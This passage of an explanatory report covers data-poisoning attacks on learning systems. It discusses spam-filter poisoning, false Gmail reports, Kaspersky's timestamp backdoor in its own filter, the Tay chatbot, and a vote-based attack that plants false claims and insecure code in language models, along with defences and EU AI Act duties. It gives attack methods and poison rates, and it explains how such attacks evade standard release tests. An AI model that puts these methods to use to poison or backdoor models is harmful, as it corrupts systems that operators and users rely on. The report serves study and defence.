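The paper describes the 300 emails as 16% of the original training mail, which doesn't match an inbox of 5,000. The word-list result used the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet discussions. A standard English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in email. The focused result comes from only 20 target messages, so the percentage is rough. When the attacker knew half the words but sent only 100 emails, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

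Knowing the target message let the attacker send much shorter emails and leave most other mail unaffected, so the victim would have less reason to suspect an attack, but it didn't reduce the number of emails needed. A word-list attack is conspicuous because it adds so much text. When the attacker sent 2% of the messages, the Usenet lists contained 6.4 times as many words as all the clean mail combined.

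The experiments trained the filter once on poisoned data and did not follow it through successive weeks. As with the anomaly detectors, the number of emails an attacker needs would depend largely on how long the organisation keeps old data. If 10,000 emails arrive every week and the filter learns equally from every email received so far, 1% of the training data is about 100 emails after the first week but 5,200 after a year.

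Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which checks individual emails, whereas the pre-update checks described earlier compare whole models. RONI trains a small filter on 20 emails, with and without the suspicious one, compares the two versions on 50 others, and averages the results over five trials. Each word-list email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple threshold caught every attack email without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. The small training set matters because one email among 10,000 would make hardly any measurable difference.

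RONI could not detect the focused attack, because the attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet and the 50 test emails contain nothing like it. Another defence, which reset the filter's thresholds after each training run, stopped legitimate mail from going to the spam folder but put almost all the spam in the "unsure" category. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested adopting RONI. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he thought he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

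### False reports to Gmail

Real spammers usually want the opposite, to get their own mail delivered. To do that, they need spam labeled "legitimate" in the training data, which Nelson and colleagues' attacker could not arrange. Users who can correct a filter's mistakes can label spam this way.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) gives a first-hand account from Google of how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The attackers needed accounts that could send reports and a reasonable guess that the reports would influence training. They didn't need to know the model, its parameters or its learning rate.

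These attempts are well established, since Google could see them, but how much they achieved is unknown. Bursztein doesn't say how many reports the groups sent, what share of the training data those reports made up, how often Google retrained the filter or whether any extra spam got through. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so an attack that shifted one classifier might have had little effect on what users received.

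Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to training. One way is to give each further report from the same account less weight. If the $k$th report has weight $1/k$, for example, a thousand reports from one account count only as much as about 7.5 single reports from separate accounts. The attacker then needs many accounts, which makes an attack more expensive but not impossible. Bursztein describes busy black markets where criminals buy accounts.

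He also recommends checks before each release, like those described earlier, that compare the new classifier with the previous one and test it on a carefully chosen set of attacks and normal messages. He further advises giving people who probe the system as little feedback as possible, and delaying it, so that they learn less from each attempt.

### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes a more detailed test, in which the security company Kaspersky attacked its own DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious emails until the company's other filters have had time to update. The network uses only technical headers, which record details such as the program that sent the email. Its training data comes from the mail of customers who have agreed to share it, and Kaspersky's main anti-spam engine labels that data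 automatically.

The imagined attacker wants DeepQuarantine to hold back all mail from a rival company. The poison is obvious spam with headers that resemble the rival's, so the engine labels it correctly and the network learns to associate those headers with spam. According to Securelist, an attacker must know which features the model uses and how Kaspersky produces its training data. Kaspersky's researchers knew both, and they added the poison directly to samples of training and test data without sending anything to the live service.

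The attack worked when more than 5% of the training data was poisoned. In a training set of 100 million emails, that would be over 5 million, which Securelist expects monitoring systems would probably detect. For a backdoor, 0.1% was enough, which is still 100,000 emails in a set that size. The poisoned headers in this version also contained a timestamp for the day of the model's release, and the network treated the rival's mail as suspicious on that day.

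Standard tests before release missed both attacks. Precision (the share of messages marked as spam that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the model finds) stayed almost the same. The test data contained the same proportion of poison as the training data, so a network that had learned the false pattern was scored as correct for applying it. The rival's genuine mail was also too small a part of the total to affect either measure noticeably.

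Kaspersky did better by comparing the scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate mail. The researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which here measures how far, on average, the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If one legitimate email in a thousand moves from a score of 0.1 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the distance is only 0.0008. To judge whether a distance was suspicious, they compared it with the distances between models trained on clean data from different periods. The test detected most of the attacks and raised no alarms about normal updates.

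The defense failed when the timestamp in the poison was a year in the future, because the new model then behaved normally on all current mail. An attacker who can wait that long doesn't need to know the release date. But the backdoor has to survive until the chosen day, and DeepQuarantine would probably have gone through more training by then. Securelist reports no test of whether the backdoor would last.

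### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and suspended it the next day. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported that Tay had denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known female game developer. In its first statement, Microsoft called Tay "a machine learning project" and described its responses as part of a learning process. A spokesperson also blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The day after the suspension, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised for the tweets.

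Much of what Tay posted involved no learning. If a user told it to "repeat after me", it posted whatever text came next. In a report that Zeus News reproduces, The Verge searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the worst were copied this way. These users needed to know only the command. They controlled individual tweets but didn't necessarily change what Tay wrote to other people.

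Tay also made some offensive remarks without such a request. The Guardian reported that when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay's answer linked him to Hitler. Walker (2016) blamed both the repeat command and learning, and quoted one of Tay's developers, who had said before the trouble started that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues instead that users exploited a badly designed function, and that a couple of illogical exchanges among almost 100,000 tweets are poor evidence of learning.

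An unprompted remark can have at least three causes. Tay might have picked up the material from its training data before launch, from earlier messages in the same conversation, or from conversations with other users since launch. Only the last would be poisoning of an online learner. Someone would have to show that Tay's answers to the same question changed after the hostile messages arrived, even for users who had never sent any. A list of tweets can't establish this without Microsoft's records of what entered training and when the model changed.

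Users therefore certainly made Tay repeat offensive text, but there is no proof that they taught it anything lasting. The developer's comment makes learning plausible, but it describes what the system was supposed to do. Microsoft's statement about "commenting skills" is consistent with either repetition or learning.

### Votes on a language model's answers

Text that a model repeats on request can become training data if the operator trains the model on users' reactions to its output. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models that learn from upvotes and downvotes. According to the paper, providers commonly collect such feedback from ordinary users and periodically update their models with it.

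The attacker can write prompts and vote on the answers, but only the model can write an answer. So the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rewards the false one. One experiment used the false statement that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in Africa, and tested whether the model would later repeat it to someone who simply asked about wags.

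The training method, KTO, uses single answers marked as good ($f=1$) or bad ($f=-1$). Its loss for each answer is

$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,(r-z_0)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The quantity $r$ is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become compared with the original model, $z_0$ measures how far the model has moved in general, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method reacts. An upvote raises the probability of the answer and a downvote lowers it.

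The random choice makes each vote more effective. Suppose a model gives the false answer with probability $p$. The attacker gets to reward it in a share $p$ of attempts, and the resulting push on the model's preference is roughly proportional to $1-p$, because an answer that is already almost certain can't become much more likely. The expected effect of an attempt is therefore proportional to

$$p(1-p),$$

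which is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely and about 0.01 when the model gives the false one only 1% of the time. The prompt makes each attempt roughly 25 times as effective as waiting for a rare mistake.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the attack on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and checked the results on another, Qwen 2.5-7B. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They tested the tuned model without the attacker's instructions, first by having it choose between a true and a false answer and then by asking it open questions.

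| False content | Chosen in two-option questions | Produced in answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompt | No clear effect |
| Fake financial news | 81% | No clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false answer about the animal 5% of the time and the fake news 34% of the time. The attack hardly changed its score on a short test of general knowledge, so an operator who monitored only such tests would not have noticed the attack.

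The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news, the effect was statistically significant. In one test with 10,000 clean examples for every 100 poisoned ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback does little to counteract the poisoned examples because the feedback concerns other subjects.

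The results are much weaker for open questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots. For the invented animal and the fake news, the model went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of answers contained false content. The results were stronger for insecure code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to replace its knowledge with a new claim.

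The training method also seems to matter. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers instead of single ones, the reported rates were only 11% for the two-option questions and 5% for open ones. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable to those of KTO, but judging by these rates, DPO seems to have been considerably harder to poison in this test.

This attacker needed a model that follows the instruction to choose at random, a provider that trains on the resulting votes, and the ability to submit a few hundred of them. They didn't need access to the company's computers or knowledge of the model's parameters, the other users' data, the loss function, the learning rate or the amount of clean feedback. GPT-5, a commercial model, produced the false statement in 43% of 150 attempts, so more capable models can follow the instruction to choose at random too. Hillel and colleagues did not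 train GPT-5 on any votes or attack a live service in these experiments.

The second condition is harder to judge from outside. Hillel and colleagues say only that providers update "periodically", and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. They cite OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) in GPT-4o when they describe the risks of learning from feedback. That case is relevant because it concerns a deployed product, but the problem arose without an attacker and doesn't show that a few hundred hostile votes would noticeably affect such a product.

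Their experiments also covered only one round of training. If a provider updates repeatedly, later feedback might weaken the false claim, or the attacker might reinforce it with new votes. Limiting each account's influence, as Bursztein recommends for spam reports, would make it harder to collect several hundred votes. A provider could also ignore votes on answers whose wording comes straight from the prompt. Hillel and colleagues tested neither measure, and the second would discard some legitimate feedback, such as votes from users who ask a model to correct their own text.

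### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning, but only for those it classifies as high-risk. The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A high-risk online learner must therefore meet this standard after its updates as well as at release.

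Under the fourth paragraph, developers of systems that continue to learn after they go on the market must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act calls these feedback loops, and developers must take suitable measures against any that remain. The fifth paragraph requires systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the measures must include ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which the Act defines as an attempt to manipulate the training data set. The Act does not prescribe a particular filter or test, or limit how often a system may update.

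These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the first of them, those for stand-alone systems, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The new dates depend on the type of system:

- For stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, the date is 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same date.
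- For high-risk AI that is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device or a machine, the date is 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

The opening of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes. Standards matter because Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act relies on general words such as "appropriate". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models.

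Article 15 would not normally cover the systems in this section, because ordinary spam filters and chatbots like Tay fall outside the listed high-risk fields. It could cover a recruitment tool that keeps learning from employers' decisions, or a credit model that retrains on data about the lender's own customers.

Even for those systems, it is unclear whether the fifth paragraph covers an attack like Hillel and colleagues'. The attacker in their experiments is an ordinary user who writes prompts and votes as the service allows, so a provider might argue that no "unauthorised" party was involved. A regulator could reply that being allowed to vote does not give a user permission to corrupt the model, so the provider has to protect the system against such an attack. The fourth paragraph may fit better, because the model's own false answer returns as training data and makes similar answers more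 likely, which is a feedback loop whether or not the user had permission to vote.
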